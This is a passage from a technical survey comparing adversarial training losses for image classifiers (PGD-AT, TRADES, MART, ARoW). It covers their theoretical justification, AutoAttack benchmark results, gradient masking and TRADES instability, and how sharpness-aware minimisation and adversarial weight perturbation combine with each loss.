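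The product penalty in the TRADES theorem avoids this failure. With c = 1 and losses measured in bits, the clean loss and the penalty each approach 1 for the scores ±1/n, so their total approaches 2. A constant score of 1 gives a clean loss of 1.17 and a penalty of 0.45, for a total of 1.63, and its robust risk is the optimal 1/2. The product penalty is lower when scores of the same sign are further from zero, while the KL penalty is lower only when the scores agree more closely. Replacing the product form with the KL divergence therefore removed a useful property, although this example doesn't prove that the product form is consistent in general.

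One recent result does cover a loss of the TRADES type, but for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, use squared error for both terms, with equal weights:

T = E [ (f̂(x) − y)² + max over x′ of (f̂(x′) − f̂(x))² ]

Here f̂ is the estimate and f the true function, and the adversarial risk R is the average of the largest (f̂(x′) − f(x))². If σ² is the variance of the noise in y, then

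(T − σ²)/5 ≤ R ≤ 2(T − σ²)

The upper bound follows from splitting the error f̂(x′) − f(x) into the change under attack and the clean error, then using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The lower bound follows from the same inequality. Lowering T to the noise level would therefore guarantee an adversarial risk of zero. The proof depends on squared error, so it doesn't apply to labels and the KL divergence, where a tiny change in the prediction can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

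### What "theoretically motivated" can mean

In terms of 0-1 errors, MART's risk, R_misc, is the robust risk plus a nonnegative term, so it is an upper bound on the robust risk, as ARoW's is. Both bounds exceed the robust risk only on misclassified images that the attack moves to a different wrong label. Yang and colleagues describe ARoW as theoretically well motivated and write that MART has no such explanation, which is unfair to MART in terms of 0-1 errors.

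Adding any nonnegative term to the robust risk gives an upper bound on it, so an upper bound alone doesn't justify MART's choice of term. Similarly, ARoW's bound alone doesn't justify choosing its weight over CoW's.

Another way to compare the trained losses is by the smallest value each can take on an image with a robust error, assuming a perfect attack. Dividing a loss's average by its smallest such value gives an upper bound on the robust risk.

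| Method | Function the perfect attack maximises | Loss on an image with a robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | cross-entropy | at least 0.69 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | KL divergence | at least 0.62 |
| MART | cross-entropy | at least 0.69 |
| ARoW, λ = 3, no smoothing | cross-entropy | at least 0.56 |
| ARoW, λ = 3, no smoothing | KL divergence | can be close to 0 |

PGD-AT has the most direct justification, because its loss replaces the robust 0-1 error in a single step. The PGD-AT bound also holds for MART, because MART's loss is never lower than the cross-entropy on the same attacked input. MART's bound is therefore no tighter than PGD-AT's, so it gives no reason to prefer MART.

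For TRADES, the theory supports separating accuracy from stability and penalising unstable predictions without using the label. The specific choices of KL divergence and a weight of 6 are based on experiments. ARoW's theory supports ignoring perturbations that correct a wrong prediction, but the usual KL attack can return a harmless input even when an adversarial example exists, leaving that example unpenalised.

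## How the four compare under strong attacks

Accuracy under PGD can be badly misleading. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that eight of the 49 published models Croce and Hein re-tested with AutoAttack lost more than 30 percentage points of their originally reported robust accuracy. A fair comparison of PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and ARoW therefore needs AutoAttack. It also needs the same training set-up for every loss, because early stopping alone can improve robustness as much as a new loss.

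### All four under one protocol

Yang and colleagues ran such a comparison for the 2023 ARoW paper. On CIFAR-10 they trained a WRN-34-10 for up to 120 epochs with a 10-step attack at a radius of 8/255. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 60 and 90, and averaged the network's weights from epoch 50. The penalty weight λ was 6 for TRADES, 5 for MART and 3 for ARoW. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three random seeds, with standard errors in brackets.

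| Method | AutoAttack | PGD-20 | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 53.98 (0.14) | 57.50 (0.12) | 87.02 (0.20) |
| TRADES | 54.31 (0.08) | 56.79 (0.08) | 85.86 (0.09) |
| MART | 51.84 (0.09) | 57.84 (0.13) | 83.17 (0.18) |
| ARoW | 55.15 (0.14) | 58.38 (0.09) | 87.65 (0.02) |

ARoW has the highest accuracy on all three measures. Under AutoAttack, it leads TRADES by 0.84 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. TRADES leads PGD-AT by 0.33 points, about twice the standard error, which could easily be chance with three runs each. TRADES also has 1.2 points less standard accuracy than PGD-AT, so it offers little advantage on this network. MART comes second under PGD-20 and last under AutoAttack.

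The next table covers other datasets and a smaller network. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | SVHN, ResNet-18 | Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 62.20 / 28.66 | 92.75 / 47.66 | 92.25 / 87.19 | 82.42 / 49.30 |
| TRADES | 62.23 / 29.07 | 91.62 / 51.06 | 91.92 / 88.19 | 82.41 / 49.63 |
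| MART | 59.76 / 29.68 | 91.64 / 49.95 | 92.14 / 87.88 | 74.87 / 49.61 |
| ARoW | 62.38 / 30.42 | 92.79 / 51.93 | 92.26 / 88.54 | 82.53 / 51.33 |

ARoW again leads in every comparison, though its 0.9-point lead on SVHN is smaller than the standard error of the TRADES result. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it leads by 1.7 points with λ = 5. With λ = 3, the value used for the larger network, it reached 50.1%, which would cut the lead to about half a point. The order of the other three methods varies by dataset. MART is second on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN it beats PGD-AT by 2.3 points.

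Yang and colleagues also compared ARoW with TRADES at five attack radii from 4/255 to 12/255. In one experiment they changed the radius in training, and in the other only in testing. ARoW scored higher under AutoAttack at every radius in both experiments, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on the usual radius of 8/255.

There are good reasons to discount these leads somewhat. Yang and colleagues invented ARoW and chose its settings themselves, but mostly took the competitors' settings from earlier papers. As in the 2022 experiments, they chose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. This could also hurt a method whose PGD accuracy is unreliable, because the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy may not have the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

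The standard errors measure only the variation between seeds. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 55% has a further sampling error of about 0.5 points. Comparing two methods on the same images cancels part of this error, but differences of a few tenths of a point remain doubtful.

Label smoothing accounts for some of ARoW's lead, because only ARoW used it in the main comparison. In the 2023 experiments, smoothing raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.31% to 54.66%, while ARoW reached 55.01% without smoothing. When both methods use smoothing, ARoW leads by 0.5 points. In the 2022 version of the paper, the same comparison gave a lead of only 0.07 points, so ARoW's advantage in robustness seems real but small. Its advantage in standard accuracy is larger, at 1.3 points when both methods use smoothing.

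### GAIR-AT, a clear case of gradient masking

GAIR-AT, the version of PGD-AT that weights images by how quickly PGD makes the model misclassify them, shows that ranking methods by their accuracy under PGD can be very misleading. In the CIFAR-10 comparison on WRN-34-10, it reached 67.27% accuracy under PGD-20, almost 9 points more than ARoW. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 46.41%, more than 5 points below MART. On SVHN, it fell from 70.3% to 38.3%.

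Running AutoAttack's components separately helps to explain the fall. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10.

| Method | APGD on cross-entropy | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIR-AT | 63.14 | 46.48 | 49.35 | 55.19 |
| MART | 56.30 | 51.87 | 51.28 | 58.59 |
| ARoW | 56.37 | 55.17 | 56.69 | 63.50 |

Square is 8 points stronger than APGD with the cross-entropy loss against GAIR-AT, so following the gradient of that loss is a poor way to find the network's adversarial examples. Square is 7 points weaker than APGD against ARoW, as expected when gradients are not masked.

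APGD-DLR also follows gradients, yet it is the most effective of the four attacks against GAIR-AT. The network's logits therefore carry useful gradients, but an attacker has to use a different loss to exploit them.

### Does MART mask gradients?

Yang and colleagues conclude that MART masks gradients too, because its accuracy is 5 points higher under APGD with the cross-entropy loss than under FAB. Wang and colleagues had found evidence against this in their own black-box tests.

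The two findings are compatible. The MART paper's tests would have detected a network on which gradient-free attacks beat PGD. MART still passes a test of this kind, because its accuracy is 2.3 points higher under the gradient-free Square attack than under APGD on the cross-entropy. Such tests can't show whether a gradient attack on another loss would be stronger, and MART is vulnerable to such an attack. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the difference of logits ratio lowers MART's accuracy by 4.4 points but ARoW's by only 1.2.

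MART trains against a cross-entropy attack, which can miss adversarial examples even when it finds the highest loss. "Gradient masking" therefore seems too strong a description of MART on this evidence. Its training has made the model more robust to the cross-entropy attack than to others. Square also falls short by a much smaller margin for MART than for ARoW, so there may be some masking as well.

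The gap also varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, MART's accuracy falls 3.7 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, less than that of TRADES (4.4) or ARoW (4.3). On SVHN, it falls 10.6 points, compared with 11.4 for PGD-AT. MART's drop is clearly the largest of the four only on CIFAR-10 with the large network, where it is 6.0 points.

MART's figures in the main comparison are also inconsistent. MART has 51.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 51.28% under FAB alone, but the same network can't be more accurate under AutoAttack than under FAB. The two numbers must come from different networks or test runs, so the differences between MART's accuracies under different attacks are approximate.

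*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, by Yin and Ruan, reports a stranger result. Its WRN-34-10 trained with MART scored 68.3% under a single gradient step, 71.6% under 7 steps of PGD and 58.3% under 20. Seven steps should lower accuracy more than one does. Either the figures contain a mistake or the network's loss surface made the 7-step attack less effective. The paper doesn't report AutoAttack results for this network, so it is hard to tell which.

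### TRADES runs that only look robust

TRADES behaved well in the comparison above, but it can also produce masking, depending on the random seed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at λ = 3. Two runs with identical settings and different seeds gave these results in per cent:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square | AutoAttack |
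| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Someone choosing between these networks by clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy would pick the unstable one, even though it is half as robust. Li and colleagues call a run unstable if its accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under the Square attack. They trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted the unstable ones.

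| λ | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A low penalty weight, small batches and a high learning rate all make instability more likely. At the usual penalty weight, λ = 6, instability is rare. The runs behind these results kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. When Li and colleagues cut the rate at epochs 100 and 150, none of the three runs at λ = 3 was unstable, but all three at λ = 1 were. Those unstable runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

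Runs seem less likely to be unstable on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at λ = 1 and none at λ = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at λ = 1, all three at λ = 3 and none at λ = 6. Reporting only PGD accuracy in a sweep over λ can therefore make low weights look better than they are, particularly when there are many classes.

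### Where the instability comes from

To find the point at which a run goes wrong, Li and colleagues tracked the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how far an attack is from having finished its work:

FOSC(x′) = ε · Σ_i |g_i| − Σ_i (x′_i − x_i) · g_i

Here g is the gradient of the cross-entropy at the attacked input x′, and i indexes the colour values. If the loss were linear around x′, FOSC would be how much the attack could still raise the loss without leaving the attack radius.

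For an image with two colour values, a radius of 8 levels and a gradient of (0.5, −0.25), FOSC is 6 − 6 = 0 if the attack has moved the values by +8 and −8, which is as far as it can go in the best direction. If the attack has moved both values by +8, FOSC is 6 − 2 = 4, because the second value is at the wrong limit.

In the unstable run, FOSC jumped at epoch 102 while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. Plots of the loss around an input showed a jagged surface, where the gradient at one step poorly predicts the gradient at the next. FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so it would miss gradient masking caused by multiplying all the logits by 100.

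Li and colleagues' explanation is that neither the KL attack nor the penalty uses the label, so the network can reduce the penalty by shaping its loss surface so that the attack fails, without becoming more stable.

Three observations fit this account. When instability began, the gradient of the KL penalty spiked while that of the clean cross-entropy stayed steady. In some epochs the network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, which should never happen if the attack works. Keeping the TRADES loss but replacing its attack with PGD on the cross-entropy eliminated the overestimation. Accuracy under AutoAttack was then 20.0%, about the same as in ordinary runs, but clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

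The replacement test is the best evidence because it changes only the attack. It also gives another reason for ARoW's released code to use a cross-entropy attack on CIFAR-100.

Some runs recovered without help. A difficult batch caused one unusually large update, clean accuracy dipped, and FOSC fell back almost to zero. The remedy imitates this:

1. After each epoch, measure FOSC on the validation images.
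2. If it is above a threshold, reject that epoch's checkpoint.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which provokes a large update.

For the previously unstable seeds, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, compared with 20.1% for ordinary runs. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, close to the 24.4% for ordinary runs. Clean accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than in ordinary runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, the first remedy tried, did not solve the problem.

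However, the KL attack can't be the only cause of such failures, because MART, which trains on attacks that maximize cross-entropy, can fail too. The supplement to *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* reports results for WRN-28-10 networks trained for SVHN with a million generated images. Accuracy fell from 59.6% under PGD-20 to 15.2% under AutoAttack for TRADES, and from 52.3% to 22.9% for MART. Such drops aren't unavoidable on SVHN, since Al-Najjar and Jelasity found 64.0% robust accuracy in another WRN-28-10 also trained with generated images.

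### Weight averaging and weight decay

The comparison on WRN-34-10 looks quite different without weight averaging. Yang and colleagues trained the networks both ways and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Without averaging | With averaging | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 51.35 | 53.98 | +2.63 |
| TRADES | 53.16 | 54.31 | +1.15 |
| MART | 50.95 | 48.94 | −2.01 |
| ARoW | 52.95 | 55.21 | +2.26 |

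Without averaging, ARoW is 0.2 points behind TRADES in robustness, a difference small enough to be due to chance. ARoW is still 2.1 points ahead in standard accuracy, so it offers a better trade-off, but its lead in robustness on this network depends on averaging. TRADES beats PGD-AT by 1.8 points without averaging and by almost nothing with it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that ARoW gains so much from averaging because its changing weights make the averaged networks more diverse. But PGD-AT, which has no such weights, gained even more. A simpler explanation is that averaging limits robust overfitting, and that PGD-AT and ARoW had more to gain from this than TRADES. ARoW still came first in the SVHN and Fashion-MNIST comparisons, which used no averaging, so its lead doesn't always depend on averaging.

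MART is the exception, probably because of weight decay. Yang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for most networks but found that it worked poorly for MART on WRN-34-10 when combined with averaging. They therefore used 0.0002, the value from the original MART paper, for MART in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, where it reached 83.17% standard accuracy and 51.84% under AutoAttack. The averaged MART network in the table above reached only 78.41% and 48.94%, presumably because it used the larger value.

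If so, changing one optimiser setting added 2.9 points under AutoAttack, more than the entire gap between PGD-AT and MART in the main comparison. Training every method with the same weight decay may therefore be unfair to MART, even though the protocol looks uniform.

### Extra data and activation functions

More training images help more than any of the changes in the loss. Yang and colleagues compared three recipes, using either 500,000 photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection or a million synthetic images from a diffusion model. The plain recipe uses the TRADES loss as in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The improved recipe keeps that loss but adds a running average of the weights and the SiLU activation function, also called Swish. SiLU multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, which gives a smooth curve in place of the kink in a ReLU. The last recipe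 adds the same improvements to ARoW. Each cell gives standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Recipe | WRN-28-10, photographs | ResNet-18, photographs | ResNet-18, synthetic images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES, plain | 89.69 / 59.58 | 87.07 / 53.16 | 82.61 / 52.82 |
| TRADES, improved | 90.47 / 60.57 | 87.67 / 56.24 | 83.46 / 54.22 |
| ARoW, improved | 91.57 / 60.91 | 89.04 / 56.54 | 86.72 / 55.57 |

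On the ResNet-18 with extra photographs, the new activation function and averaging together added 3.1 points of robust accuracy to TRADES, while replacing TRADES with ARoW added 0.3. With synthetic images, the two improvements together and the switch to ARoW each added about 1.4 points. The experiment didn't test the activation function and averaging separately, so either could be responsible for most of the 3.1-point gain.

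ARoW's advantage is again clearer in standard accuracy, which is 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than with the improved TRADES recipe. HAT, the variant of TRADES with helper examples, is within 0.2 points of ARoW under AutoAttack in all three columns. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ARoW's margins over HAT are not significant, but point out that ARoW is easier to implement because HAT needs a second network trained in advance.

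Longer training helps when there are enough images. Yin and Ruan trained a small residual network with Swish on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. After 100 epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.7% with TRADES and 51.7% with MART. After 400 epochs, according to the supplement, it was 58.2% with TRADES and 53.9% with MART, so TRADES's lead grew from 3.0 to 4.3 points.

### Independent comparisons

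Groups that invented neither TRADES nor MART have also compared the two. The largest recent comparison is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 networks and 13 training methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses both losses as baselines for a new method. In the table, the 2025 row comes from *PRBench*, the 2026 rows from the activation paper, and the rows with generated images from the supplement to Yin and Ruan's paper. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack.

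| Test | TRADES | MART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 2025 | 53.15 / 48.99 | 53.84 / 46.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 2026 | 51.59 / 46.98 | 52.12 / 45.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 2026 | 27.44 / 23.05 | 27.41 / 22.19 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images, small residual network | 61.88 / 58.21 | 60.18 / 53.92 |
| CIFAR-100, generated images, WRN-28-10 | 37.88 / 33.02 | 38.56 / 33.91 |

MART leads in three of the five tests under PGD-20 but in only one under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 it trails by 1.1 to 4.3 points, in line with the 2.5 points that Yang and colleagues found on WRN-34-10. Its one AutoAttack win is on CIFAR-100 with a large network, where it also beat TRADES in their comparison. MART may suit that combination, but two results are too few to be sure.

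MART fares slightly better against PGD-AT than the WRN-34-10 comparison suggests. *PRBench* reports 46.34% for PGD-AT under AutoAttack, 0.6 points below MART. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also puts MART 0.6 points ahead on a ResNet-18, at 45.0% under APGD, down from a 2.5-point lead under PGD-40. MART's clean accuracy in that comparison was 4.9 points lower than PGD-AT's.

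The definition of MART varies too. *PRBench* lists its loss with ordinary cross-entropy in place of boosted cross-entropy. If the code matches that formula, the benchmark tested MART without its margin term.

*PRBench* also includes variants that help to separate the effects of the attack and the training loss. One variant, KL-PGD, uses the KL attack from TRADES but, like PGD-AT, trains on the cross-entropy at the attacked input. It had 87.55% clean accuracy and 44.77% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.83% and 46.34% for PGD-AT. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the KL attack is more effective, based on a combined score that also counts clean accuracy and training time. However, changing only the attack lowered worst-case robustness, as measured by AutoAttack, by 1.6 points.

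Another variant, clean logit pairing, resembles TRADES but penalises the squared distance between the two probability vectors instead of the KL divergence. It reached 49.05% under AutoAttack, against 48.99% for TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower. The choice of KL divergence therefore matters little for robustness here, even though Zhang and colleagues argued against using distances when they introduced TRADES.

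None of these independent comparisons includes ARoW. Its lead over the other three therefore rests on experiments by its own inventors.

### The strongest current networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard and collection of robust networks, ranked mainly by accuracy under AutoAttack. Its strongest CIFAR-10 entries have usually used the TRADES loss, including the improved recipe with SiLU activations and weight averaging. A 2023 recipe that trains on images from better diffusion models kept the TRADES loss and raised the scores further.

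Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked networks from that recipe again in 2026, along with several from RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 network they tested at a radius of 8/255 was a WRN-70-16, with 93.26% standard accuracy and 70.7% accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks. On CIFAR-100, the highest accuracy under attack was 44.3%, for a WRN-70-16 whose developers had modified its internal features after training to make it more robust.

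The 70.7% is 15.5 points higher than ARoW's result on WRN-34-10 without extra data, a setting where TRADES and ARoW differed by less than one point. Part of the 15.5-point gap comes from the larger network, and most of the rest probably comes from the generated images. It is an open question whether ARoW would still improve results with a network and training set this large.

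## Placing the losses inside a sharpness-aware outer loop

PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and ARoW normally use gradient descent, which takes the gradient at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead takes the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. SAM works with any differentiable loss, so it can be used with all four.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues designed SAM for ordinary training in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). A large network can reach a very low training loss at many settings of its weights, some of which do much better than others on new data. SAM looks for a flat minimum, where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. The test loss has a slightly different shape from the training loss, and this difference should matter less at a flat minimum.

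With L(θ) for the average training loss, v for a change in the weights and ρ for the weight radius, SAM's objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) ]

The maximum equals L(θ) plus the sharpness, which is the largest rise in the loss within the radius. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability and under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is at most this maximum plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². In practice they replace the extra term with ordinary weight decay.

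Finding the exact maximum would be too expensive, so SAM treats the loss as linear near θ. The best shift is then a step of length ρ along the gradient g:

v = ρ · g / ‖g‖

SAM computes a second gradient at θ + v and applies it to the original weights θ. The exact derivative would also account for how v changes with θ. Foret and colleagues drop that part, and keeping it made results worse in an early experiment. With SAM, a wide ResNet's error on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default.

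The second gradient favours flat directions. Suppose, for example, that the loss has a second derivative of 1 in one weight and 10 in another, and its gradient at the current weights is (1, 1). After an uphill step of length 0.1, the gradient is (1.07, 1.71). Ordinary gradient descent would change both weights equally, but SAM changes the second one more because the loss is sharper in that direction.

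Sharpness-aware minimization computes a gradient at shifted weights and applies it at the original weights. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain that, from the original weights, this gradient usually points closer to the highest nearby loss than the local gradient does. Moving against it therefore leads more directly away from the worst nearby weights. They also find that the shifted gradient often approximates the direction of the highest loss poorly, and that taking several uphill steps can make the approximation worse.

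### One loop for all four losses

In the pseudocode below, `attack` and `surrogate` are replaceable functions. The rest of the loop is the same for every method.

```
for each batch (x, y):
    x_adv = attack(theta, x, y)            # 10 steps of PGD, weights fixed
    g = weight_gradient(surrogate, theta, x, x_adv, y)
    v = rho * g / length(g)                # step uphill
    h = weight_gradient(surrogate, theta + v, x, x_adv, y)
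    theta = theta - learning_rate * h      # start from the original weights
```

For PGD-AT, `surrogate` is the cross-entropy on `x_adv` alone, while the other three methods also need the clean input. Dividing by the length of g prevents a method with larger losses, such as MART, from getting a larger shift. But the images with the largest gradients still have the most influence on the direction of the shift, so the choice of surrogate affects both the uphill step and the final update.

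The loop leaves three choices open.

In PGD-AT, the attack and the weight shift both raise the cross-entropy on the attacked image. In TRADES, the attack raises the KL divergence and the shift raises the whole loss. These goals are consistent because the clean cross-entropy doesn't depend on the attacked input, so raising the KL divergence also raises the whole loss. In MART and ARoW, the attack raises a different function from the training loss, so the attack and the shift don't target a single worst case. Keeping each method's usual attack is simplest for a comparison because only the optimiser changes. Replacing the KL attack with a cross-entropy attack would avoid the failures described earlier for TRADES and ARoW, but it would also change the method.

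After the weights shift from θ to θ + v, one can either rerun the attack or reuse the adversarial input found at θ. The input that best fools the network at θ may not best fool it at θ + v. For PGD-AT and TRADES, reusing the old input can only understate the worst-case loss at the shifted weights. For MART and ARoW, a new attack could even lower the training loss, because the attack maximizes a different objective.

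MART multiplies its penalty by 1 − p_y(x) and ARoW by 2(1 − p_y(x′)). These factors depend on the network's weights, so they change when the weights shift from θ to θ + v. Treating the surrogate strictly as a function of the weights requires recomputing the factors at θ + v. Keeping their values from θ instead prevents the shift from raising the loss merely by increasing the factors, but it also removes the hidden cross-entropy terms of MART and ARoW from the update.

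### Counting passes

In ordinary training, SAM doubles the computation per update because it uses two gradients instead of one. In adversarial training, the attack already takes most of the time, so a second weight gradient adds little. The table lists the number of forward-and-backward passes for PGD-AT with a 10-step attack.

| Update | Attack | Weight gradients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
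| PGD-AT alone | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| With SAM, same attacked inputs | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| With SAM, attacking again | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Reusing the attacked inputs adds about 9% to the compute for a PGD-AT update, while attacking again doubles it. For TRADES, MART and ARoW, reuse adds about 17%, raising an update from 12 passes to 14, because each weight gradient involves both the clean and the attacked images.

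### One step by hand

As an example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1) and the input x = (0.5, −0.2) has true class y = +1. The loss is logistic, log(1 + exp(−y · score)), with natural logarithms. The attack radius is ε = 0.1 and the weight radius is ρ = 0.05.

1. The clean score is 2 · 0.5 + (−1) · (−0.2) = 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.263. The attack moves each input value by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. The attacked input is (0.4, −0.1), its score is 0.9 and its loss is 0.341.
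2. The gradient with respect to the weights is −0.289 · (0.4, −0.1) = (−0.116, 0.029), where 0.289 is the probability of the wrong class. The length of the gradient is 0.119.
3. Rescaling it to a length of 0.05 gives the shift (−0.0485, 0.0121), so the shifted weights are (1.9515, −0.9879).
4. At these weights, the attacked input has a score of 0.879 and a loss of 0.347.
5. The gradient there is −0.293 · (0.4, −0.1) = (−0.117, 0.029).
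6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update takes the original weights from (2, −1) to (2.0117, −1.0029).

Without SAM, PGD-AT would have moved the weights to (2.0116, −1.0029). The difference is tiny because a linear model's gradient on a single image always lies along the attacked input, so SAM can change only the gradient's length, here by 1.5%. With many images or several layers, SAM can also change the gradient's direction.

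Attacking again at the shifted weights from step 3 would return the same input, because the best attack on a linear model depends only on the signs of the weights, and the shift reversed neither sign. The example weights would change only slightly. MART's factor 1 − p_y(x) would rise from 0.231 to 0.236, and ARoW's factor 1 − p_y(x′) from 0.289 to 0.293.

Using TRADES as the surrogate changes the direction of the uphill step. If its attack finds the same input, (0.4, −0.1), and λ is 6, the shift is (−0.0492, 0.0088). This shift affects the clean-loss term and the robustness term differently.

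| Part of the TRADES loss | Original weights | Shifted weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.263 | 0.269 |
| KL penalty, multiplied by 6 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Total | 0.314 | 0.319 |

The total loss rises, as it should, but the penalty falls. The shift makes the classifier less confident, which raises the clean cross-entropy and brings the two predictions closer together. In this example, SAM therefore searches more for the worst nearby accuracy than for the worst nearby stability. A larger λ would give stability more influence over the direction of the shift.

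### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies the same idea to adversarial training, but with a separate radius for each layer. Wu, Xia and Wang, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), limit the shift v_l in layer l to a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights:

‖v_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖θ_l‖

The main experiments use γ = 0.005, so each layer's weights move by at most 0.5% of their norm. As in SAM, the final update applies the gradient computed at the shifted weights to the original weights.

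A relative radius makes sense because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. A network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. If the second weight falls by 0.05, the output falls by 5% in the first network and by 50% in the second. With a fixed ρ, the second network therefore appears much sharper. With AWP's limit, the second weight could fall by at most 0.5% in either network.

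In the worked step, the weights (2, −1) have a length of 2.236. If they are treated as one layer, AWP with γ = 0.005 would shift them by 0.011, less than a quarter of SAM's 0.05, and raise the loss from 0.341 to 0.342. SAM's default radius comes from ordinary training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to suit adversarial training.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a more thorough search for the worst weights helps. Using 5 or 10 uphill steps instead of one gave almost the same robust accuracy. Alternating two or three times between attacking the inputs and shifting the weights helped little and took much more computation. They therefore default to one attack followed by one uphill step, which they report adds about 8% to training time, close to the 9% estimated by counting passes.

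Reusing the attacked inputs probably works because the weights shift so little, and it fails for larger shifts. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier studies of flatness for measuring the loss at distant weights with attacks made for the original weights, which severely underestimates the loss.

### AWP with PGD-AT, TRADES and MART

The main experiment trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a 10-step attack. Wu and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each attack and omit standard deviations because all were below 0.4 points.

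| Method | Standard (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-AT | 86.07 | 56.10 | 52.60 |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 85.57 | 58.14 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 53.08 |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36 | 59.27 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 51.10 |
| MART with AWP | 84.43 | 60.68 | 54.23 |

AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.1 points for both TRADES and MART, but by only 1.4 for PGD-AT. These gains are larger than most differences between the losses under a common protocol. AWP also slightly raised standard accuracy for TRADES and MART.

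The choice of loss still matters inside AWP, but a ranking of the losses is only valid for the optimiser that produced it. With AWP, TRADES's lead over PGD-AT grew from 0.5 to 2.1 points, and MART went from 1.5 points behind PGD-AT to 0.2 ahead. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, weight averaging helped PGD-AT most and hurt MART.

The TRADES baseline of 53.08% exactly matches the AutoAttack score of the network Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, so it may come from that network rather than a new run. If so, other differences in training could account for part of the 3.1-point gain. The baseline is still reasonable, since Yang and colleagues reached 53.16% when they trained TRADES on the same architecture without averaging.

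AWP may also reduce the signs of gradient masking in MART. One sign is that MART's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher under the black-box SPSA attack than under PGD-20, while PGD-AT's was 5.3 points higher. With AWP, MART's gap grew to 2.1 points.

Much of AWP's benefit comes from limiting robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, using γ = 0.01, and compared the best and last checkpoints under PGD-20.

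| Dataset | PGD-AT, best / last (%) | With AWP, best / last (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 53.36 / 44.49 | 59.12 / 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 / 44.44 | 55.39 / 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 / 20.82 | 30.71 / 30.28 |

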